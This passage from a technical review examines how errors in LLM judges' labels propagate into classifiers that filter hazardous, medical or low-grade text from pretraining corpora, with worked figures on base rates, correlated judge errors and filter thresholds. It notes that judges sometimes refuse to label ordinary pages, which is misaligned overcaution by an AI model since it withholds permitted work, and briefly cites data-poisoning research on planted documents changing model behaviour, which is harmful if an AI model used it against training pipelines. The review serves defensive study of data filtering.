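| Truly harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 15% | 99.99% |

About 85% of the documents labelled hazardous are harmless. If the errors are random within each class, a student could still learn from these labels, because the 4,995 false alarms would be scattered among 999,000 harmless documents. The label "hazardous" would appear on 0.5% of harmless documents of any kind and on 90% of truly hazardous ones.

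Developers rarely train on such a lopsided sample, and balancing it concentrates the errors. If the developer keeps all 5,895 documents labelled hazardous and an equal number labelled safe, the share of harmless documents with the wrong label rises from 0.5% to 46%. A perfect student would then score a plainly harmless page at 0.46, just under the usual cutoff of 0.5. Using values of a and b measured on random web pages would also give the developer the wrong threshold. Checking the documents labelled hazardous before balancing is better, and experts could read all 5,895 in about 98 hours at a minute each.

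### Errors that follow the content

Suppose 10,000 of the million documents are harmless vaccine protocols, and all 4,995 false alarms are among them. The judge's overall false-positive rate is still 0.5%, but it is 50% on vaccine protocols and zero elsewhere. A student that can't tell one protocol from another will score all of them at about 0.5. With the corrected threshold of 0.4525, the filter would remove all 10,000, twice as many harmless documents as the judge flagged.

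The judge's misses can also cluster. If the 100 missed hazards all concern one toxin, the student learns that pages about this toxin are safe. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would also remove a great deal of harmless text. The developer can't detect the problem from the labels alone, because an error that the student can predict from the text looks the same as a correct pattern.

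More labels from the same judge don't help either. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split a student's expected error into two parts:

total error ≈ KL(truth ‖ judge) + average KL(judge ‖ student)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger training sample shrinks the second part but leaves the first untouched.

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's labeling errors with artificial ones. The team trained BERT on each set of labels to sort sentences by which of nine relationships they describe, then tested it on correct labels. JoCoR and SiDyP are training methods designed for noisy labels.

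| Source of the label errors | Labels correct | Plain BERT | BERT with JoCoR | BERT with SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 65.1% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Artificial, always the same wrong class for each true class | 50% | 41.0% | 44.9% | 59.6% |
| Artificial, depending on the text | 50% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.5% | 51.6% | 53.3% | 64.3% |
| Vote among 164 rules written by experts | 82.5% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 85.9% |

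BERT was 15 points more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but only four points more accurate when the labels came from Llama. Llama's errors were far more frequent in some classes than in others, and it tended to confuse related classes. BERT did worst when each class had one fixed wrong label, so errors that depend on the text aren't always the most harmful. At a 50% error rate, the fixed wrong label is as common as the right one. In a yes-or-no task, this is the case where a and b add up to 1, and the formula gives every document the same score.

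A judge that makes fewer errors can even produce a worse student. In the same task, Llama 3.1 405B was right 55.2% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 52.7%, but the 405B model's student scored 54.8%, while the 70B model's student scored 60.3%.

Lu and Smith found something similar with two small judges, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and a RoBERTa student, a relative of BERT. On film reviews, replacing gold labels with the judge's labels lowered the student's accuracy by less than a point. On a highly imbalanced set of tweets containing hate speech or offensive language, the larger judge's labels lowered performance much more. Accuracy fell from 91% to 84%, and macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, fell from 75 to 57. With the smaller judge's labels, macro-F1 was 65. Both the judge and the student did consistently worse on the rare classes, which matters for hazard filters because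 the documents they need to find are also rare.

The students were also less stable. Lu and Smith trained each one five times and measured the share of texts that got the same label every time. For political manifestos, it was 82% with gold labels and 30% with labels from the 7B judge. Two developers who train on identical labels could therefore remove noticeably different documents. Developers today would choose much stronger judges than this, so their losses would probably be smaller.

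### Judges compared with people

In May 2026, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz published human scores that averaged 0.77 points below the judge's. They concluded from these scores that many of the educational classifier's faults begin with the judge.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the team chose pages. It favoured pages whose scores changed most under rewriting. It also drew pages evenly across the judge's scores, so the judge's average was about 2.5, compared with about 1.3 on FineWeb-Edu's random test pages. Some pages got high scores by chance, and any second scorer would tend to rate those lower. The annotators were master's students, so their disagreement with the judge doesn't prove it wrong. If the whole gap were a constant 0.77 points, raising the threshold by that much would correct it, but the average isn't enough to tell whether the gap is the same for every kind of page.

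*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) compared 12 possible judges on 100 pages before choosing one. With the same rubric, their root-mean-square errors ranged from 0.96 to 1.61 points. Llama 3 70B, the original FineWeb-Edu judge, was among the worst, with errors of 1.42 with an English prompt and 1.61 with a Romanian one, and it failed to follow its instructions 21 and 35 times, respectively. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B had the lowest error. However, the reference labels were only partly human, because a single student labelled the pages and the educational scores for half of them came from FineWeb-Edu's own classifier.

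Even a check this small is more direct than the one in *Repetition over Diversity*, which chose Llama 3.3 70B for German mainly because the model did best on general benchmarks. The F1 scores of the paper's student classifiers, from 72 to 90 at the thresholds used, measure agreement with Llama.

*FUSE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, is closer to hazard filtering, although it concerns chatbot answers rather than web pages. Its main judge is GPT-4o-mini, which Maini and colleagues also used as their judge. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 answers from 0 to 100 for how usable they would be to someone who wanted to cause harm. The experts agreed well with one another (intraclass correlation 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts' average (95% interval 0.38 to 0.79).

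The judge's harm scores were 18 points too high on average. The gap was smallest for the answers that the experts rated most harmful, so the judge mainly exaggerated the harm in milder ones. The experts also scored 50 conversations for how well the chatbot resisted pressure. The judge's scores were again too high, by 24 points, with the largest gap for the conversations that the experts considered worst. Because a high score on this rubric means the chatbot behaved safely, the judge was too lenient here, whereas it had been too strict when scoring harm. A developer who changes the rubric therefore can't reuse an old correction.

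A judge may also refuse to label a page. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) measured refusals in a related task, in which nine models were asked to rewrite hate speech without the hate. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 33%, depending on the model and dataset, and were highest on the dataset with the most names of social groups. Labelling a page is a milder request than rewriting it, so judges may refuse less often.

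Missing labels would damage a hazard filter, because a judge is most likely to refuse the worst pages. Dropping those pages would remove the clearest positives from the training set. Ye and colleagues gave texts without a usable label a random one, which did no harm in their tests because almost no labels were missing. With a yes-or-no hazard label, this would mark about half of the refused pages as safe. It would be better to send refused pages to a person or a different judge.

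### Asking more judges

Asking the same judge several times cancels some random errors but not its consistent ones. A second judge can help more. Suppose a second judge with the same error rates checks the 5,895 positives from the earlier example. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm 810 of the 900 real hazards and only about 25 of the 4,995 false alarms. Precision would rise from 15% to 97%, and recall would fall from 90% to 81%. But if the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, precision would reach only about 24%.

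Judges do repeat one another's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For ten judges this gives about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

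Using better models doesn't stop judges from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found more shared errors among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues saw the same pattern among leading judges, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit.

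A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered incorrectly usually chose the same wrong answer.

That last figure suggests another way to use several judges in a hazard filter, which is to count a document as hazardous when any judge flags it. One good judge is then enough to catch a hazard that the others miss. The judges' false alarms also add up, so this method is better for choosing documents for experts to read than for assigning final labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with trusted labels to choose the voting method, because the best one depends on whether most judges or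 only a few share an error.

### Labels that record doubt

Disagreement among people about a text can be informative. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews work in which researchers trained models on the distribution of annotators' answers instead of the majority answer. However, a language model's probabilities only partly match patterns of human disagreement, and how closely they match varies between models.

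Probability labels would stop a borderline page from counting as much as a clear weapons protocol when training a hazard filter. They wouldn't correct the judge's confident mistakes. If the judge gives every vaccine protocol a 0.95 probability of being hazardous, the student learns 0.95. Li and colleagues found that Gemini's stated confidences poorly matched its accuracy, which is another reason to check the probabilities against gold labels before using them.

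Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, let the judge name several possible labels when it was unsure. On three tasks, GPT-3.5's answer was 14 to 27 points more likely to include the right label when the prompt asked for all plausible labels instead of one. Training the student starts with equal weight on every candidate and gradually shifts weight towards those the student rates as more probable. It also sets aside texts for which the student's top label is not on the judge's list.

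| Task | Judge with examples in its prompt | Student of single labels | Student of candidate labels | Student of gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 77.2% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| BANK | 68.9% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| RCT | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 84.5% |

Students trained on single labels beat this judge on all six tasks, and training on candidate labels improved them further. On the tasks in the table, they still fell well short of students trained on gold labels. The gain from candidate labels depends on having many classes. In a yes-or-no task, naming both labels gives the student no information, so a developer would need finer categories, such as the type of weapon or the safe, topical and toxic classes used by Mendu and colleagues.

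### Finding wrong labels during training

Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a wrong label often produces a large loss (the penalty for a mismatch between prediction and label). Co-teaching trains two networks at once and keeps the examples with small losses, on the assumption that their labels are correct. JoCoR does the same and also pushes the two networks to agree.

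In Ye and colleagues' relationship task, JoCoR added eight points when the errors were random but fewer than two with Llama 3 70B's labels. It lowered the score by five points with the experts' rules, whose labels were already good. They also tested JoCoR on a yes-or-no task, detecting numerical claims in financial text. It raised accuracy from 90.5% to 92.1% when Llama's labels were about 90% correct. Giving Llama examples made its labels about 96% correct, and JoCoR then lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5%.

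When a hazard is rare, selecting by loss may also discard a genuine example that is unlike the others, because it has a large loss, as a mislabeled document does. Xia and colleagues select reliable examples separately within each class, which stops harmless documents from crowding out the whole hazardous class. Their method may still discard an unusual hazard in favor of more typical ones.

Confident learning uses cross-validation to look for wrong labels. It flags a "safe" label if a student that didn't train on that document gives it a hazard probability at least as high as the average for documents labelled hazardous. A person then reviews the flagged documents, or they are removed from the training set. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a document's true class, not on its topic. If the judge has labelled nearly every vaccine protocol hazardous, the student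 predicts the same for the held-out protocols, and confident learning doesn't flag the wrong labels.

Robust losses limit how much a single label can affect the student. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the loss on a document labelled hazardous is 2.3 if the student gives that label a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 if it gives 0.001. Under absolute error, one of the simplest robust losses, it rises only from 0.9 to 0.999. A few absurd labels then have less effect on training, but so do correct labels on hazardous documents that the student rates as unlikely to be hazardous.

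SiDyP, Ye and colleagues' own method, did better with language-model labels than the alternatives they tested. It looks up the labels of similar texts, keeps the most likely candidate labels for each text, and trains a second model to turn the judge's label into the probable true one. On the relationship task, it raised BERT's score from 51.6% to 64.3% with Llama 3 70B's labels. Because it relies on similar texts having better labels, it should help least where the judge gets a whole subject wrong.

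### Spending a small budget of gold labels

Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which of the 7B judge's labels to replace with gold ones. The first prompted the judge several times with different examples and replaced the label whenever its answer changed. On the imbalanced tweets, this raised the student's macro-F1 from 57 to 74, almost matching the 75 from gold labels alone. The second replaced the labels for which the judge's probabilities were least certain, and reached only 61. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels, so part of the gap could come from using more gold labels. Repeated prompting also multiplies the computation needed for judging, and it can't find mistakes that the judge makes every time, which only labels from another source can reveal.

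Experts can also label a sample that the judge has already labelled, to estimate a and b. With 500 known hazardous documents, an estimated miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Estimating the false-positive rate takes a larger sample because the rate is so low. Among 10,000 random harmless documents, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 50, and the margin of error would be about 28% of the estimate. A developer who suspects that error rates depend on the content would need separate estimates for vaccine research, pandemic news and other topics where errors are likely.

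For graded scores, developers can fit a curve that converts the judge's scores to the experts' scale. *FUSE* used a curve constrained only to never fall as the judge's score rises. The curve lowered the chatbots' average harm scores from 69–78 to 52–56. Such a curve corrects the scale but can't fix the order of documents that the judge ranked wrongly.

Another remedy is to mix gold labels into the training set, as O'Brien and colleagues did, which gives the student some examples with better labels. But their experts labeled scientific papers and Llama labeled web pages, so the gold labels couldn't directly correct Llama's mistakes.

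### Learning from weak and coarse labels

Rathi and Radford used their medical filter to test whether a larger model trained on a weak classifier's labels can become more accurate than that classifier. For the weak classifier, they trained a probe on a bidirectional model with 13 million parameters, using varying amounts of data, up to half of their labelled set. They labelled the other half with this classifier and used those labels to train a probe on their 224-million-parameter model. They then compared both probes' predictions with the original labels.

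The larger student was more accurate than its teacher at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying whole documents. Rathi and Radford don't establish why. One possible reason is that half of their training set was about four million tokens but only 64,000 documents, and random errors cancel out better over more examples. The weak document classifier may also have made more systematic errors, which the larger model then copied.

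The document result means that a developer who labels documents with a cheap model shouldn't count on a bigger student to correct errors in the labels. Students that classify whole texts can still beat their teachers, as Xia and colleagues' students did on all six of their tasks. The reference labels in Rathi and Radford's test also came from models, so "more accurate" means closer to a better judge.

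In a second test, they trained token classifiers without any token labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited the label of its document or sentence. Many inherited labels must have been wrong, since only half of the text in the web documents that their filter flagged was medical. Even so, these classifiers were only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels. Language models trained on text filtered by these classifiers lost nearly the same amount of medical ability, though the gap widened somewhat for larger models.

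Coarse labels probably work because the errors are spread so widely. A word such as "because" appears in both medical and other documents, so it gets a middling score, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones and scores higher. A developer could therefore have a judge label whole pages, which takes far less work than marking passages, and still train a student to find the relevant passage. This may be harder for weapons text than for medicine. If one paragraph in twenty is hazardous, 95% of the tokens labeled "hazardous" are harmless. Most of them will be ordinary chemistry or biology that appears on few other pages in the sample, so the student may score that text as hazardous too.

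## 2026: what classifier errors do to the model trained on the filtered corpus

A classifier's F1 doesn't show how much a language model trained on the filtered corpus will know about the unwanted subject or about other subjects. The experiments that measure this use small models and harmless proxy domains.

### Flipping a good classifier's verdicts

Rathi and Radford took the verdicts of their best token classifier and flipped some of them at random, so that a medical token counted as ordinary text or the reverse. At each noise level they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of flipped verdicts is r, then

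error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The term a(1 − r) is the share of verdicts that were correct and stayed unflipped, and r(1 − a) is the share that were wrong until a flip corrected them. With an accuracy of 0.89 and 10% flips, the error is 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, or about 19%.

The study measured the filter's effect on the models as a compute slowdown. A successful filter raises a model's loss on medical papers. If a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same loss with a hundredth of the computation, the slowdown is 100. The slowdown shrank as a power law as the classifier's error rate rose, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by the same factor. An increase from 11% to 22% therefore reduces the slowdown by the same factor as an increase from 22% to 44%.

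This is probably because a model learns from the medical text that remains, and the first flips increase that text by the largest proportion. The table is based on the assumption that the classifier errs equally often on medical and other tokens.

| Verdicts flipped | Wrong verdicts | Increase in remaining medical text, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | – |
| 10% | 19% | 71% |
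| 20% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 34% | 29% |
| 40% | 42% | 23% |

Random flips are a poor model of errors that depend on content, because they leave a little of every medical topic in the corpus. They also affect harmless text far more often than medical text. *DETER* describes a similar token classifier that marked 9.2% of the corpus as medical at its best threshold. If 9.2% of tokens are medical, flipping 10% of the labels on 1,000 correctly labeled tokens would wrongly keep about nine medical tokens and wrongly remove about 91 others. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore leave very different amounts of medical text in the corpus.

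Even with no flips, 11% of the verdicts were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what changes when a perfect filter starts to let a little through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using text whose labels they knew. They had a language model translate English children's stories into Spanish, combined the two sets, tried to filter out the Spanish, and trained 64-million-parameter models on what remained. The models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. The published figures imply about 720 million Spanish tokens, so a filter that misses 1% still leaves about seven million, which is plenty for learning common words.

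The same paper proposes a training method that tolerates missed documents. The method reserves a small set of the model's weights for the unwanted subject, lets documents labelled as covering that subject update only those weights, and sets them to zero after training. In a test where the unwanted subject was Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories also mostly changed the reserved weights. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the finished model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from under 1% of that unlabelled text. In a test on Wikipedia, the method hurt the model's performance on general text as much as a 5% cut in training computation would.

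### Removing more text to make up for a weak classifier

A developer who can't improve a classifier can still lower its threshold to remove more text. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and again trained models of up to 521 million parameters. With enough scale, the stricter filters came closer to the goal of producing a model with little medical knowledge but much other knowledge. Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can filter well if the developer sets it for very high recall and trains a large enough model.

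This works because a strict filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text but only part of the rest, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. *DETER* uses a fairly weak document classifier, a linear model on a frozen encoder's vectors with an F1 of 0.78. The table uses the classifier's published precision and recall to estimate these proportions for 1,000 documents, 91 of them medical, assuming medical and other documents are about equally long.

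| Threshold | Documents removed | Medical documents left | Other documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 5% of the text | 49 | 45 | 906 |
| Gives the highest F1 | 107 | 14 | 879 |
| Removes 20% of the text | 200 | 1 | 799 |

The strictest threshold removes 13 of the 14 medical documents that the highest-F1 threshold leaves in, and only 9% of the remaining non-medical documents. Yet F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.62. A developer who tunes a hazard filter for F1 may therefore choose a threshold that is far too lenient.

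The evidence that adjusting the threshold can make up for a bad classifier is weaker than it sounds, though, because Rathi and Radford swept the threshold of their best classifier, which ranks tokens well. They did not repeat the sweep with a classifier that ranks tokens badly, which would have to remove much more text to reach the same recall. When they compared classifiers, the more accurate ones made better filters. The 99% recall behind the last row of the table is also measured on the documents that the judge, Qwen3-30B, labelled medical. The *DETER* team checked the judge against 300 documents that they had labelled by hand, and its F1 was 0.89. If those documents were a random sample, only about 27 of them were medical, so the judge's own miss rate is very uncertain.

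Strict filtering also made the models worse at everything else. The damage is usually greatest in neighbouring subjects, as Shilov and colleagues found when they filtered biology out of Wikipedia and trained 254-million-parameter models. Their weak filter removed articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier had marked as biology. Their strict filter also removed those marked as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. The next table shows the share of the training computation that an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss.

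| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 93% | 33% |
| General subjects | 110% | 115% |

The strict filter barely reduced knowledge of biology further, but it greatly reduced knowledge of related subjects. Knowledge of general subjects improved because the team kept the amount of training fixed, so more of it went to articles on those subjects. Lowering a classifier's threshold should work better than dropping whole subjects, because it removes the articles that look most like biology first, but the experiment did not test this.

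### Why two F1 scores can't be ranked

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the classifier with the higher F1 score was the less effective filter. Their document classifier has an F1 of 0.941 on web pages, and their token classifier has 0.894. But in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 30, while removing tokens slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000.

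The two scores were measured against different kinds of labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the documents, while the token labels came from the sparse autoencoder's features and contained known errors, so even a classifier that was always right would get an imperfect score on them. The share of positive examples probably differed too. An accuracy of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.894 are consistent only if about half of the test tokens were medical, whereas the document classifier flagged just 18% of web documents.

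Scores also depend on whether they are computed by document or by token. A document classifier is scored as fully correct when it flags a page that is half about medicine, although the filter then discards the other half too. Since only half of the text in the flagged documents was medical, the document filter would have a precision of about 0.5 if scored token by token, and its F1 could not exceed 0.67 even with perfect recall. The classifier may still be excellent at its assigned task of deciding what a page is mainly about. To compare document and token filtering directly, the team trained 521-million-parameter models on the output of each filter at many thresholds. For the same medical loss, the models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers.

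However, both classifiers learned to recognise text about medicine, while a filter should remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of that text may not mention medicine at all, so a classifier with no errors on either test could still leave it in.

### What a larger model might learn from the leftovers

The case for strict filters assumes that large models can learn a lot from little text. The same ability could help them learn from the hazardous documents that the filter missed.

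In Rathi and Radford's experiments, both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. But they warn that this trend may reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous skill from a few documents. Shilov and colleagues share this concern and cite research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the hazardous documents a filter misses work the same way, a larger model with a larger corpus needs a filter with a lower miss rate. The comparison may not hold, however, because ordinary hazardous pages aren't designed to influence a model.

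Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, give another reason to distrust results from small models. They mixed invented biographies into web text and counted how many facts models of different sizes could recall. At a given mixture, models below a critical size memorized almost none of the biographies, while those above it memorized most of them. A 70-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times, in a mixture that was 20% biographies.

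Their explanation is that a small model reduces its overall loss most by using its limited capacity for common web text. A larger model has capacity to spare for rarer material, so it starts to learn a set of facts when they make up a smaller share of the corpus. A developer could therefore test a filter on a small model, find no hazardous knowledge, and then train a large model that memorises what the filter missed.

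This seems to conflict with the finding that the first errors do the most damage, but both can be true because some medical facts are very common and others very rare, whereas every biography was equally common. A model can learn the common medical facts from the little medical text left after filtering, long before it learns the rare ones. The biography experiments also used mixtures of 10% or more, and weapons text is far rarer, so they don't show how large a model would have to be to learn from a few thousand missed documents.

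How often each fact appears in the documents the filter misses probably matters more than the total miss rate. If a protocol appears on 100 pages and the filter catches 99% of them, one copy is likely to remain. But dozens of copies might remain if all the filter's misses concern the same protocol.

### LittleLearner: a filter that keeps only the safest text

Li and colleagues tested a very strict filter on a broader boundary than medicine. They wanted a corpus with nothing above American elementary-school level, so they arranged every step to reject a text when in doubt:

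- a word-age rule dropped texts in which more than 5% of the words are usually learned after age 12;
- a fastText classifier trained on Gemini's labels screened the rest;
- ModernBERT, which took 50 times as much computation, checked about 266 million texts that had passed both;
- fixed rules removed equations and other advanced notation;
- a final blocklist removed texts with words much more common in the rejected material.

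When Gemini's votes were tied, the text got the higher grade. The finished corpus has 88 billion tokens, about 7% of FineWeb-Edu.

On 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading, the filter kept none of the passages above the limit and about 35% of those within it. The team had used this collection while designing the filter, so a second test on WeeBit, an outside collection of graded texts, is more convincing. On WeeBit, the filter kept about 42% of the elementary passages and 2.48% of 6,000 harder ones. Most of the harder passages it kept were stray web-page text or simple stories. Only three, or 0.05% of the 6,000, contained ideas that were clearly too advanced.

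Among the elementary passages in the textbook collection, those the filter wrongly removed had a median length of 205 words, compared with 115 for those it kept, and their sentences were much longer. The filter therefore lost the harder part of the material it was meant to keep. A strict hazard filter would probably do something similar to biology texts, keeping school lessons on cells and removing advanced virology.

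The team then trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. The larger models did better at elementary mathematics and somewhat better at Grades 6 and 7, but all three scored near the bottom of the scale on Grade 8. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the 5-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. Neither further training on more advanced problems nor worked examples in the prompt closed the gap. The model also answered a question about Schrödinger's cat incorrectly, saying that it was a cat with two faces.

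This is good evidence that a strict filter can remain effective as a model grows, at least up to 5 billion parameters. It also shows that rejecting most of the wanted text need not hurt performance if enough remains. On elementary mathematics, the smallest filtered model beat its unfiltered counterpart, which had to split its capacity across many more subjects.

Filtering out hazards is harder because the developer wants to keep nearly all of the corpus, not 7% of it, and because a small leak could matter more. The grade-level filter removed Grade 8 algebra along with the years of practice it builds on, whereas a model that already knows biology might need only one missing protocol. The team searched the corpus for 126 technical phrases from higher grades and found them in 0.09% of passages. If those passages are of average length, they contain about 80 million tokens, though many may mention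 the phrase only in passing.

### DETER: training against the removed documents

Most developers discard the documents the classifier removes, but *DETER* used some of them to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents, which changes the weights to make those documents harder to predict. It then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need for further training to bring the model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. For a model with about one billion parameters, the attacker would need 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering and gradient ascent. The second figure is about twenty times the first, but only 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

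The method needs two thresholds on the same classifier. The team removed the top-scoring 20% of the text, to miss as few medical documents as possible, but trained against only the top 5%, where precision was 94%. About three of the 49 suppression documents in the earlier table were therefore not medical. Each of these harms the model twice, because the model never learns from it and is also trained to predict similar text badly. A missed medical document stays in the ordinary training data, and suppression can offset it only if the effects of suppression spread to documents that weren't used for it.

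Biology suffered most among the subjects the team wanted to keep. In the largest model, filtering raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.44, and suppression brought the increase to 0.59. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression brought the increase from 0.49 to 1.01. False positives can't explain all of this, since medical pages also contain biology. The team tried suppressing only the medical tokens within the chosen documents. This harmed biology slightly less at the method's default setting but made the model easier to retrain. They suspect that errors in the token labels are partly to blame.

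### Test sets made with the classifier under test

*DETER* uses the same classifier to choose the training text and to divide held-out web documents into medical and general test sets, and warns that the test sets may therefore share the classifier's errors. If the classifier wrongly removes pages about animal viruses from the training text, it also keeps such pages out of the general test set, so the general score doesn't reflect the damage. If it misses pages about a tropical disease, those pages count as general text, and a model that learns medicine from them gets a better general score.

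Filtering alone reduced the largest model's loss on the general test set by 0.02 but increased its loss on biology questions from an outside benchmark by 0.44. Because a general test set can miss this kind of downside, the team also tested on medical papers and licensing exams.

Other tests also share a source with the filters they evaluate, though less obviously. Rathi and Radford cleaned their test papers with the same token-labelling method that produced the classifier's training labels, so both could miss the same kind of medical term. They also gave their models medical exams, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two of them, but they had based their definition of medicine largely on the topics in those exams. For one of their tests, Li and colleagues had Gemini sort quiz questions into elementary and advanced, and Gemini had also labelled the classifiers' training data.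 WeeBit is a better check because its grade labels came from its publishers. An equivalent check for a weapons filter would use documents and questions that experts collect without using the classifier, its judge or the papers behind its rubric.

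## 2026: changes of style, subject and language

A student can match its judge on held-out documents and still fail on the rest of the corpus, because the held-out documents usually come from the same sources as the training ones. Suppose a developer trains a student on 1,000 hazardous documents (970 scientific papers and 30 forum posts) and 1,000 harmless ones (40 papers and 960 ordinary web pages). On a held-out sample with the same mix of sources, a student that flagged every paper and nothing else would catch 97% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flag only 4% of the harmless ones. But it would miss every hazardous forum post and flag every paper on a medical journal's website, including the harmless ones.

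Distribution shift occurs when the documents a classifier is used on differ from those it was trained and tested on. The formula that adjusts scores for a new base rate doesn't correct for it, because the formula assumes that hazardous documents look the same in both sets.

Real training sets contain similar shortcuts. In O'Brien and colleagues' training set, most of the rewritten papers were hazardous and most other documents were harmless. A classifier that could only recognise rewrites, and labelled them hazardous and everything else harmless, would be right on 80% of the set, compared with 66% for one that labelled everything harmless.

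Nait Saada and colleagues found that a quality classifier used document length in this way. The texts in one of their good collections, a set of instructions and answers, were shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to prefer short pages. The preference remained when the team changed the range of lengths in the good collection, and disappeared only when they chose web pages of matching length as the negatives.

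### The same facts in encyclopedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how much style alone affects a student's score. They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu student and with the two students that Su and colleagues had trained on labels from Mistral and Nemotron.

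| Student | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose past the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Student of Mistral 8x22B | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Student of Nemotron-340B | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column follows the paper's main text. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, which is probably a mistake, since the main text lists the three students separately.

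An average rise of 0.3 points can substantially increase the number of pages the filter keeps, because few pass to begin with. The FineWeb-Edu student's estimated precision and recall imply that it keeps about 7.5% of random pages. If another 6% crossed the threshold and few fell below it, the filter would keep roughly three quarters more pages. A customer's review of a rose and chocolate tea crossed the threshold when its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which the FineWeb-Edu recipe rounds up to 3. The score of a lesson on binary code, originally 4.17, hardly changed. In a second sample, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

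Some of the rise may be correct, because the FineWeb-Edu rubric rewards coherent, well-organised writing and the judge might also score the tidier version higher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't have a judge score both versions at scale, and their human scoring of 100 pages compared people's scores with the judge's, so the study can't separate the student's own bias from the rubric's. The rewriting model also made mistakes, which is why they call their figures approximate. The three students share an encoder, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than similar results from three unrelated classifiers would be.

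The same test would be easier to interpret for a hazard filter. Two pages with the same instructions are equally hazardous however well they are written, so any change in classification is an error. The more worrying change is probably in the opposite direction from the one in this study. A student classifier trained on hazardous examples mostly from scientific papers may give the same content a lower score in casual prose and let it through.

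It is unknown how often rewriting pushes a hazardous page below a filter's threshold, and the 5% to 7% found for educational quality can't be assumed to apply. Educational value is partly a matter of style, whereas the name of a toxin usually survives a rewrite, so hazard scores may change less. But hazardous pages are much rarer, so each one missed matters more. If rewriting pushed 6% of all pages across a quality threshold, the corpus would be somewhat worse, but if it pushed 6% of hazardous pages below a hazard threshold, a filter's recall would fall from 95% to about 89%.

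### From papers to forums, transcripts and code

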